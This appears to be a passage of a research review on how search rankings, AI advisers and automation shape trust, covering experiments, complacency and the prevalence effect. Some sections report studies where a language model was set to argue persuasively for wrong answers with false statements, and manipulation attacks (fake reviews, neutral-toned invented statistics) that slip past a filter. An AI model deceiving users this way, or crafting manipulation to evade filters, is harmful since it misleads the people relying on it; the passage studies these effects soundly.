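This could be a coincidence, since small groups allow few possible percentages, and an increase from 35 votes to 41 is 17.1%. But the later manuscript may have reused some or all of the 2016 data, so the two results may not be independent evidence. If the same people produced the 17.1% both times, the fall from 44.2% to 34.6% came from adding or removing people only in the top-answer group. That would further weaken the comparison, because the two groups would no longer come from a single random assignment.

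### What people read, and where it ranked

Epstein's team cite *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) among the replications of the 2015 study, but the 2021 experiment found no effect of ranking on opinions.

Draws and colleagues recruited people with mild opinions on five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Each person saw ten search results, with equal numbers supporting and opposing the claim, ranked with one of three levels of bias. Most people changed their opinions after viewing the results, but the change did not depend on how biased the ranking was. The researchers had publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so readers could tell if they chose a favourable subgroup afterwards.

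The two experiments can both be right because a biased ranking could influence people in two ways. In an order effect, people give more weight to a page because it ranks higher. In an exposure effect, people are persuaded by the view that most of the pages they read support, and the ranking matters only because it determines which pages they read. Earlier experiments on the search engine manipulation effect put mostly one side's pages at the top, so they could not separate the two effects.

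In the warm-up experiment, people opened six to eight of the 30 results, mostly from the first page. Someone who saw a biased ranking could easily read several results favouring one candidate and hardly any favouring the other. With only ten results and both views on the same page, people were probably more likely to come across both. Draws and colleagues' exploratory analysis also suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they examined. That analysis was not their planned main test, so it is weaker evidence than the finding about ranking.

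If exposure is what matters, reading further down the list would not protect someone researching an invented subject, such as the Apollo-9 bracelet, because every page about it presents the same side.

### Higher clicks without higher trust

Researchers have often treated a preference for top results as evidence of trust. Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021), in *Misplaced trust?*, review experiments in which people chose top results over more relevant or credible ones and conclude that people must trust search engines to put the best results first. Their own survey of 2,012 German internet users found that people who knew less about search engines were more likely to trust Google. But a one-time survey can't show whether that trust came from good results, Google's reputation or something else.

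Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured clicks and trust separately in three preregistered experiments with 3,196 people. Each person saw a mock results page for a question about Covid-19, with the results in random order, and clicked the one they would use. The researchers then highlighted one result, without moving it, and asked how trustworthy it was. On some pages, they put misinformation among the top results.

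People clicked higher-ranked results more often but did not rate accurate results as more trustworthy when those results ranked higher. They strongly distrusted the misinformation, even near the top, and its presence did not reduce their trust in the accurate results below it. Clicks therefore showed which results people relied on but were a poor measure of trust.

This finding is reassuring about obvious falsehoods on a familiar subject, but it is harder to apply to careful manipulation. In the first experiment, the misinformation was extreme claims from social media that vaccines were unsafe for children, while the accurate results came from established medical websites. A fake product review, like the ones CORE produced, gives readers fewer clues that it is false. Being asked to rate a result may also make people think about it more than they would in an ordinary search.

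The third experiment added warning banners across the top of the page, similar to those Google shows when its results may be unreliable. One banner reduced people's trust in accurate results, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it also reduced trust in misinformation. These banners don't identify which results are unreliable, and more specific warnings may work better. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) found that alerts about biased rankings reduced the manipulation effect.

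### Learned trust or saved effort

Learned trust makes a person think a result is less likely to be bad, while a long list takes more effort to check. Either can make someone stop at the first result, so their clicks alone don't show which was responsible.

Psychologists sometimes call people "cognitive misers" because they avoid mental effort when a shortcut will do. This would explain why participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments clicked high-ranked results without trusting them more. However, the theory also predicts that people think harder when the stakes are high, and participants still favoured the top results for medical questions. Perhaps one result from a reputable medical site seemed enough, or a mock search did not feel like a serious decision.

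Epstein's team argue that convenience cannot be the main explanation, because the buried-answer warm-up would not then have changed people's behaviour so much. But people who want to save effort also have a reason to change strategy when the top results keep failing. Opening the first two results in that warm-up wasted part of the two minutes, so skipping them was quickest. The warm-up also gave people practice at looking further down, and may have taught them to expect tasks on this website to take longer. Any of these could have affected the next search without changing how much people believed a top result once they had read it.

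The explanations are also compatible. People may start at the top of the list because it is easy and keep doing so because it usually works. In a conference abstract on the UK election, Epstein and Robertson (2016) attributed the search engine manipulation effect to both the order of the list and conditioning.

To separate the two, an experimenter could remove the choice of what to read. Everyone would read the same page, so nobody could save effort by skipping it. Half would see it labelled as the first result and half as the eighth, after a warm-up in which the search engine's top results had been either reliable or unreliable. The experimenter would then ask how far each person believed the page's main claim, on a scale from 0 to 100, and calculate

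effect of learned trust = (B₁ − B₈) after good results − (B₁ − B₈) after bad results

where B₁ and B₈ are the average belief when the label says first and eighth. Suppose the averages are 70 and 60 after good results, and 62 and 60 after bad ones. The effect of learned trust is then 10 − 2 = 8 points. If people favour top results only because it saves effort, the figure should be about zero, since everyone has already read the page.

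A companion experiment could test the role of effort by giving everyone the same warm-up and varying how hard it is to reach the lower results. One group would see all the summaries at once, and another would have to click through to a new screen for each. If the first group chose lower results more often, effort would explain some of the preference for the top results.

Both warm-ups in the first experiment would need to be about equally easy to pass. The experimenter could give people more time to find the buried answers and then keep everyone in the analysis, whether or not they found them.

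## AI advisers with good and bad track records

Learned trust is easier to study with an AI adviser that gives one answer at a time than with a list of search results, because nobody can save effort by stopping at the first result and researchers can decide in advance how often the adviser is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), released in November, reports four experiments of this kind. People relied more on advisers with good records, but only when the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. Otherwise, an adviser that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

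### Four conversations and a test

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. The students got 49% right, about the same as guessing would give.

Each student then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

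The adviser established its track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The student saw the correct answer after each conversation. They had already answered all four questions confidently, getting two right and two wrong. Whatever its record, the adviser agreed with the student on two questions and disagreed on the other two.

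The fifth conversation tested the effect of this record. The adviser always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer. Unsure people sometimes switch anyway, so the researchers estimated

chance of switching anyway = (1 − confidence) / 2

For this test they chose questions that the students were unsure about. Average confidence was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%.

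The second experiment was the same, except that another 128 students never saw the correct answers. The third randomly assigned 420 students to either see the correct answers or not. Its final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Instead of a conversation, some students saw only a one-line hint naming the adviser's answer. The fourth experiment recruited adults online, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant.

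The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the final test.

| Experiment and adviser | Average confidence beforehand | Saw correct answers | Adviser never right | Right half the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI conversation | 21% | Yes | 61% | 80% | 95% |
| 2, AI conversation | 23% | No | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| 3, AI conversation | 95% | Yes | 21% | – | 67% |
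| 3, AI conversation | 95% | No | 48% | – | 38% |
| 3, one-line hint | 95% | Yes | 6% | – | 25% |
| 3, one-line hint | 95% | No | 16% | – | 19% |
| 4, AI conversation | 90% | Yes | – | 55% | 90% |
| 4, human conversation | 90% | Yes | – | 45% | 51% |

A good record can make users more likely to accept bad advice. In the third experiment, among students who received feedback, 67% of those whose adviser had given four correct answers were then talked out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 21% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the good adviser and 48% for the bad one, but with about 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

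### Noticing errors without losing trust

People without feedback did resist some of the false arguments. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded 81% when arguing for the right answer and 48% when arguing for the wrong one. Yet those who had heard four false arguments relied on the adviser just as much in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They had reason to doubt themselves, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

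Even people who concluded that the adviser was unreliable sometimes followed it. In the first experiment, students who had seen the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still switched to its answer on a question they were unsure about.

The same students could not tell why the adviser kept failing. They rated honest error and an instruction to mislead as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. With search results, someone who takes a planted answer for an ordinary mistake has no reason to be more careful on the contested searches where manipulation is likely.

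### Trust that starts high

Reliance in these experiments was already high in the first conversation, which doesn't fit the simplest account of learned trust, in which people start out neutral and trust the system a little more after each good result. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 90% after four correct answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the first experiment, the success rate of the adviser that was always wrong fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in AI advisers more than they gain it. If so, a good record may matter mainly because it gives people no reason to start checking.

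This pattern does not require any odd psychology. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how a rational person would learn from an adviser's results:

expected accuracy = (S × p₀ + right) / (S + right + wrong)

Here p₀ is the accuracy the person expects at the start, S is the number of observed answers that expectation counts as, and "right" and "wrong" count the answers seen since. If someone starts at 90% and S is 10, one right answer raises the expectation to 91% and one wrong answer lowers it to 82%. Four right answers raise it only to 93%, while four wrong ones lower it to 64%, because an expectation that starts high has little room to rise. If the person never learns which answers were right, both counts stay at zero and the expectation stays at 90%, however bad the adviser is.

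Real people adjust less smoothly than this. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions with AI help and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. In 67.3% of cases, their stated estimate of the AI's future accuracy did not change. Surprising results were more likely to change it. Some of the unchanged estimates may be due to rounding, since a person whose estimate moves from 90% to 91% may not bother to move a slider. But one piece of feedback may well have less effect than four consistent ones in a row, like those in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

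The researchers' own results also show that good records can build trust. In the third experiment, the adviser that was always right persuaded 67% of people with feedback and 38% without it. Feedback was assigned at random, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 such experiments. Feedback raised reliance on the good adviser by 29 percentage points and lowered reliance on the bad one by 27. The second experiment left little room for such a gain, because advisers already persuaded about 90% of people without feedback.

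The planned test in the fourth experiment was also biased against finding a gain. The adviser argued for the right answer in 80% of the first conversations used for comparison but in only about half of the final ones, and right answers are easier to argue for. With a fairer baseline, a good record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the gain was not statistically significant when they used a larger set of first conversations.

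Feedback also showed people that two of the answers they had been most sure of were wrong, which may have made them more willing to defer to an adviser that had been right. This could explain part of the rise from 38% to 67%, but not the difference between good and bad advisers, because people in both groups learned the same thing about their own answers.

Together, the findings support the view that good results build trust, but only when people find out that the results were good. Users of a search service seldom find out, so much of the trust they seem to have gained over thousands of searches could be trust they had from the start and have seen nothing to contradict.

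Most people who take part in such experiments have probably used a chatbot before, so they may have learned their initial trust outside the laboratory. Initial trust also depends on the kind of question. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, asked 102 Colombian students whether they would turn to an AI or a person in 30 imaginary situations, without giving a track record for either. The students preferred the AI for factual questions and the person for social ones. That preference could come from their own experience, from the reputation of AI or from both.

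### What a good argument adds

The one-line hints help separate learned trust from perceived competence, because they can have a good or bad track record but contain no argument that could make the adviser seem competent.

Without feedback, hints persuaded 16% to 19% of people and conversations persuaded 38% to 48%. The adviser's record made no clear difference in either case, so most of the gap between hints and conversations probably comes from the argument itself. In the feedback groups, before the adviser had any record, conversations persuaded 61% to 74% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with about 30% for hints. The apparent high initial trust in the adviser therefore comes partly from hearing a good case for its answer.

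With feedback, a good record rather than a bad one multiplied the odds of success by about eight for conversations and five for hints. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between these effects on their main measure. People may simply have learned that the adviser's answers were a useful clue, without forming a bond through conversation.

The comparison with human advisers, however, suggests that people responded to more than how often an adviser was right. A record of four right answers helped the AI much more than it helped the humans. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the beginning. In first conversations with a disagreement, the gap was wider, at 83% to 50%.

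AI's reputation doesn't clearly explain the gap. The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was an AI or a human, though 94% of those with an AI recognised it. People with a human adviser guessed "AI" about half the time, and those who did were about as likely to switch answers as those who guessed "human" (51% and 47%).

The quality of the explanations is a more likely reason. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. When arguing for the correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations and the AI did so in about 5%. One human defended a correct answer by claiming that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Someone who hears that may attribute the correct answer to luck. An adviser's apparent competence may therefore persuade people directly and also affect how much credit they give a good record. The human advisers were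 ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer an AI to a human expert.

### Good explanations for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how explanations affect trust when people get no feedback. They showed each of 205 people 40 answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, business, history and mathematics. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Each came with a short explanation written by a language model, and the researchers varied the explanations' reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason.

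The explanation was the main reason in 65% of cases. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When people relied on their own knowledge instead, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The ratings in the first pair are nearly equal partly because of how Fan and colleagues sorted the data. People who recognised a wrong answer would often give their own knowledge as the reason, which kept them out of the explanation group. Across nearly all the ratings, the gap between right and wrong answers was 0.37 points, still small on a seven-point scale. The gap also depended heavily on how hard the question was. On easy questions, people rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in right ones at 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more, at 4.73 compared with 4.53 for right ones. Explanations with citations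 or statistics did well in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually worked better than flattery or sympathy.

Fan and colleagues also report that longer runs of correct answers were correlated with higher trust in the next answer (0.32), and longer runs of attacks with lower trust (−0.28). This is not direct evidence of learned trust, because they identified the runs from people's own ratings. According to a footnote, a rating of 1 to 3 counted as detecting an attack, and 5 to 7 as not detecting one.

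The runs of "non-attack" answers also cannot all have consisted of correct answers. The researchers give average trust after ten such answers in a row, but each person saw only ten correct answers, shuffled among 30 wrong ones. All ten would appear consecutively for only about one person in 27 million. A long run must therefore consist largely of answers that someone rated highly, whether or not they were right. Someone who rates every answer 6 will produce a long run followed by another 6 without having learned anything.

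Another of their analyses is more informative because it takes into account whether the answers were correct. Trust in an answer differed by only 0.01 points depending on whether the previous one had been correct. Trust fell by about 0.2 points over the whole session, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong. People's attitudes before the session mattered more. Those who had said they somewhat trusted AI rated the wrong answers 4.80 on average, compared with 3.86 among those who somewhat distrusted it. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a bad record reduced trust only slightly when nobody pointed out the errors.

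### Do people who trust chatbots still check them?

Neither research team let people check answers freely. Jones and colleagues told people not to use outside sources and excluded 25 who admitted doing so. Fan and colleagues used software that warned anyone who left the survey page, and they excluded nine people who left more than five times. Both studies measured reliance and trust, but neither tested whether a good record stops people from checking.

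Pyae (2026) argues in *Verification Without Distrust*, a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users released in July, that checking can be a routine that has little to do with distrust. In the survey, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, while 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers. The correlation between the two was 0.01, so people with high trust reported checking about as often as people with low trust. Some said in their own words that they usually trusted the chatbot but always checked it.

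The survey is too imprecise to show that trust has no effect at all. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and such answers contain a lot of noise, which pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first question × reliability of second)

If both questions had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.25 would appear as about −0.13. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation was −0.12, with a plausible range of −0.28 to 0.04. People with higher trust could therefore still have a modest tendency to check less. Most participants were young students, many in computing or engineering, who may have learned to check from their courses.

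People may also overstate how often they check, because careful checking sounds responsible. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), another survey, respondents rated double-checking 3.41 out of 5 on average. They were neutral on whether they check only when something looks obviously false. The researchers concluded that people do not check consistently or systematically.

Observed behaviour is less reassuring than Pyae's survey. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. People could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Some checked everything, while others accepted the chatbot's answers by default. Their existing attitudes, especially their prior trust in chatbots, explained the decision to check better than anything about the answer, so a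 wrong answer did little to prompt checking by people who tended to accept the chatbot's answers.

Yazan and colleagues measured scrutiny better because they recorded what people did. However, their participants had little reason to care at £0.10 a question, while many of Pyae's were describing their own work and studies. People who trust chatbots may also use them for more important tasks, where they check because a mistake would have serious consequences. In a survey about everyday use, this could hide an effect of trust on checking. The evidence so far suggests that trust reduces checking when little is at stake, and that habit or high stakes can keep people checking despite their trust.

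Even when people check an answer, they may not become more accurate. In the same experiment, people who consulted another AI service were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Yazan and colleagues did not randomly assign people to either source, so the result may reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

### From conversations to ranked lists

All the advisers and chatbots in these experiments gave a single answer, and most defended it with an argument. A ranked list shows competing results together, and the top result doesn't reply to objections. The one-line hint is the closest comparison to a ranked list, and it persuaded fewer than one in five people without feedback. But those people were almost certain of their own answer, whereas most people search because they don't know the answer. Jones and colleagues found in all four experiments that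 less confident people were easier to persuade. An AI search answer with a fluent explanation is more like the conversations, although users can usually open its sources.

Five conversations in one sitting also cannot show how years of daily use affect a person's habits. The students had no money at stake, and no experiment has yet withheld feedback from adults outside a university.

These findings help to interpret the warm-up search experiment, which also gave people feedback every time. Without that feedback, the warm-up might have had a weaker effect on how they searched. Search failures were also unusually easy to notice, because the top two results in the harder warm-up never contained the answer. A manipulated page does contain an answer, so a searcher who believes it will count the search as another success.

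## Why rare failures are missed after long good performance

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on how often people who supervise automatic systems for hours, such as pilots and plant operators, miss a failure. They miss many failures once they are used to a system, but a longer run of good results has not always made them more careless. In one direct test, whether they had ever seen the system fail mattered more than the length of the run.

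### Automation that fails at a steady rate

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator in two experiments. People tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for faults, and they were supposed to catch the faults it missed. For some people, the system caught the same share of faults throughout, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were detecting far fewer of its failures than the others.

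Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four participants monitored four gauges over 12 ten-minute blocks, each with 16 faults. The automated system caught 14 of the 16 at high reliability and nine at low reliability, leaving the participant two or seven to notice, each within ten seconds. The group with varying reliability was soon catching more than 80% of the faults left to them, while the detection rate of the group with steady reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but didn't catch up, although both groups had detected faults equally well without automation during practice.

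People with a system that steadily missed seven faults in 16 did not do significantly better than people with one that missed two, so a good record can't be the whole explanation. But there were probably only six people at each steady level of reliability, too few to rule out a difference. The researchers suggest that people decide early on what a system is like and don't reconsider while its behaviour stays the same. They suspected that complacency would also be a problem at 99% reliability or higher, which is closer to what people expect of a search engine, but they didn't test this.

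When watching for faults was the only task, people caught failures very well, and the system's consistency no longer mattered. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. By this account, someone looking up a repair number while their kitchen floods is at more risk than someone whose job is to check search results.

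These early experiments recorded which failures people caught, but not where they looked, so a low detection rate doesn't prove complacency. A person can check a gauge as often as its failure rate warrants and still miss a fault that lasts ten seconds.

### Training that includes failures

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology recorded how people checked an automatic aid's advice. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could verify this by clicking to open the relevant readings, and the software logged every click.

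In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether training could reduce complacency about an automated diagnostic aid. Everyone heard that the aid might fail, but only some people saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that about 21% of the participants, or about five people, still followed a wrong diagnosis. That is too few to show whether the training prevented such errors.

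The training may help only with the kind of failure that people practised. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested an aid that sometimes failed to raise the alarm, and analysed data from 23 people. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group, and the experimenter made sure they knew. The other group was only told that failures were possible. When the aid missed a fault after training, 80% of the people who had only been told about failures overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. At the second miss after training, the figures were 22% and 18%, so one real failure seems to have taught the people who had only been told about failures as much as training had taught the others.

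The aid then gave both groups their first wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the participants followed it. The two groups did about equally badly. Learning to watch for times when the aid was silent had not taught people to doubt its diagnoses. Likewise, being fooled by a fake review may not make someone more careful about a false phone number.

Companies use similar training against phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent emails to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful files. The companies send employees fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who falls for one. In a field experiment, this training did not make employees more resilient and could even make them more susceptible.

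### Five good results or twenty

Manzey and colleagues also directly tested the effect of the record's length, with 88 engineering students. The aid gave five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one. Half the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses in a row | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
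|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Fewer students made errors after seeing 20 good results and no failure than after seeing only five, though the difference was just three people. The opposite would be expected if each good result made people a little more careless. One early failure had a clearer effect. Only two of the 44 students who had seen one followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44.

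People can regain trust in a system after it fails and still keep the habit of checking it. After the early failure, students' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply, then slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed high throughout. Over the longer session, they opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure.

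Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that could have exposed it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A search company that measured checking by how often users open cited sources would count such people as careful checkers.

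The longest session lasted about two hours, and the researchers warn that in real workplaces these effects develop over months or years. A habit of checking could fade in that time, particularly if no further failures occur or nobody notices them. The students whose aid failed early also found out that it had been wrong, whereas searchers seldom find out that a result was wrong.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) applies this research to AI tools that write text and code. These tools move people from producing work to evaluating it, and some programmers compared the new role to proofreading. Programmers who were shown several suggestions at once judged them quickly by looking for familiar keywords and structures. The review is mainly about lost productivity and covers tools much weaker than those of late 2026, so it doesn't show how a tool's good record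 affects checking. The chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues is more direct evidence because it linked checking to people's prior trust.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of bad items when those items are rare, even if they have no other task. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It is compatible with the efficient detection that Parasuraman and colleagues found when monitoring was the only task, because their participants had at least two failures to catch every ten minutes, whereas a baggage screener may go months without seeing a weapon.

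In a simulated baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites laboratory miss rates of 40% or more when targets appear in 10% or fewer of the images.

The effect also appears in experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the added images showed cancer, but they were added so gradually that only about 1% of all the images in the workload did. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in one sitting, so that half of the images they saw showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.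 All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that a wrong report would not send a healthy woman for more tests, which may have made them more willing to report a doubtful case. Their false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect, but a fair one would require either adding many cancer cases to a real clinic's workload or having radiologists read thousands of normal images in a laboratory.

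Rarity seems to affect both how long people search and what they are willing to report. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes research in which people searching for rare targets gave up sooner, before inspecting the whole image. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they also look at fewer objects and become less willing to call something a target. Harmless items are affected too. In the identity checks described in *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever type of face pair was rare, matching or mismatched.

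A person who needs strong evidence before reporting something rare may be reasoning well. Suppose a glowing review with no details is 20 times as common on manipulated pages as on honest ones. If a share p of pages are manipulated, then after seeing such a review

chance of manipulation = 20p / (20p + 1 − p)

When half of all pages are manipulated, a page that the review flags is 95% likely to be manipulated. When only one in 100 is, a flagged page is 17% likely to be manipulated, so a reader who dismisses the flag will usually be right. But that reader will also dismiss flags on the pages that really are manipulated.

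The effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report that it persisted when experimenters made people wait before answering, filmed them, or used eye tracking to show them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Mixing in test targets with known answers did help in the researchers' own experiments, but mainly with real targets that resembled the test targets.

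### The cost of a better filter

A filter that removes most manipulation attacks makes the rest rarer, and because of the prevalence effect, people are then more likely to miss the ones that get through. Some researchers call this the prevalence paradox.

Email experiments partly support this. In a simulated clerical job, people handled 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group, although each person in that group saw only about three. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) instead trained people on sets of emails in which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing, then tested them on a set with 20%. People who had seen more phishing in training caught more of it in the test, but this could be because they had become more suspicious of every email, not better at recognising phishing.

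Filtering can still be well worth it. The number of attacks that succeed is

successful attacks = attacks sent × share that pass the filter × share that people miss

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants labelled 25.3% of phishing emails as legitimate. At that rate, 253 of 1,000 unfiltered attacks would succeed. If a filter blocked 90% of the attacks and people missed the remaining 100 at twice the rate, about 51 would succeed. Even if people missed all 100, the filter would have prevented more than half of the harm.

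The paradox matters more when one successful attack is enough, as when a single stolen password lets an intruder into a company's network. The attacks that pass a filter also differ from the ones it catches. SCI-Defense, the filter for product listings, caught most of CORE's sales arguments but hardly any invented statistics written in a neutral tone. If a shop used it, shoppers would see fewer of the crude attempts that might have put them on their guard, and the remaining ones would be harder to recognise.

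### When it makes sense not to check

Evans and colleagues describe the response to rare targets as "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, because unlikely events usually have not happened. Low scrutiny can also be adaptive, because a check is worthwhile only when the loss it is expected to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes.

Suppose a bad result would cost a shopper $50, and checking takes a dollar's worth of time. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a bad result is above 2%. At 1%, the expected loss is 50 cents, and at 30% it is $15. If checking reveals only half of all bad results, as it might when the shopper looks inattentively, the threshold rises to 4%.

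Researchers who give people an unreliable adviser and count how many fail to check its advice must therefore show that checking was worth the effort. Checking was often not worth it in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, at £0.10 a question.

But people don't always weigh chance and loss as the rule requires. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets carried a higher reward. When reward and frequency conflicted, though, frequency had the stronger effect. This could lead people to check too little for rare but serious errors, although the result depends on the size of the rewards.

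The rule also leaves out two benefits of checking. A check improves the person's estimate of how often the service fails, which helps with later decisions. It can also protect others if the person reports a bad page and the service removes it. A check that costs a shopper $1 and saves them an expected 50 cents could therefore be worthwhile for shoppers as a group, though no individual has much reason to make it.

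### Why a good record misleads under attack

To use the rule, a person needs an estimate of how likely the next result is to be bad. Laplace's rule of succession gives one from past results:

chance that the next result is bad = (bad results + 1) / (all results + 2)

After 98 good results in 98 trials, the estimated chance of failure is 1/100. The added numbers keep the estimate above zero even when no failure has happened yet. The formula Biswas and colleagues used for a rational learner gives the same answer if the learner starts out expecting 50% accuracy and gives that expectation the weight of two observations.

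With $50 at stake and an estimated 1% chance of failure, the expected loss is 50 cents, so a check that costs a dollar is not worthwhile. But Laplace's rule assumes that every query, including the next one, is equally likely to go wrong. That is reasonable for a gauge that sticks at random, but not for manipulated search results, because manipulators target the queries where a high ranking brings in money.

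Suppose the 98 good results were for football scores, spellings and opening hours, and the 99th query is a contested one about which boat alarm to buy. The person has no past results for purchases, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of failure of (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or 50%. That figure reflects a lack of data rather than evidence of danger, but it shows that the reassuring 1% barely applies to the new query.

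Averages also understate the risk because manipulators prefer queries where more money is at stake. Suppose that in 90 of 100 searches a bad result would cost $1, and none is bad. In the other ten it would cost $50, and one is bad. Multiplying the overall failure rate of 1% by the average stake of $5.90 gives an expected loss of about 6 cents a search. The actual average loss is 50 cents, because the bad result occurs in a $50 search.

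A manipulator could exploit even people who calculate correctly. If shoppers check only when more than 2% of results are bad, a manipulator with no rivals in a market can keep the rate at 1.9%. Each shopper then expects to lose 95 cents per purchase, which is less than the dollar a check would cost, so nobody checks. Over a million purchases, the losses total $950,000. Rival manipulators would struggle to keep the rate this low, since each would gain by adding one more bad page. The rate could then pass 2% well before shoppers had any reason to revise their estimate.

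## Tests of citations, labels and warnings on search pages

Shoppers have good reason not to check search results when bad ones are rare and checking takes time. A search service can change that by making checks quicker, as source links are meant to do, or by showing people which results need checking, as warnings, labels and confidence marks are meant to do.

In experiments, people trusted AI answers more when the answers included links, even if some of the links were false. Few people open these links in everyday searches. Warnings reduced the influence of a biased ranking, especially when they marked individual results. A "Sponsored" label did little to reduce the influence of a persuasive chatbot.

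### One answer, six presentations

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 4,927 US adults to one of six ways of presenting the same search answers. The text came from Google's AI Overviews and answered nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. People rated each answer on seven-point scales for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, which the researchers combined into a trust score.

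One group saw the plain text without links and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the same text formatted as an ordinary Google snippet and was told that AI had not written it. On average, people trusted the AI version less, but either the layout or the description could be responsible because both differed between the groups. This was also the only result whose significance level changed when the researchers checked it by randomly reshuffling people among the groups. Of the nine topics, only inflation showed a clear drop in trust.

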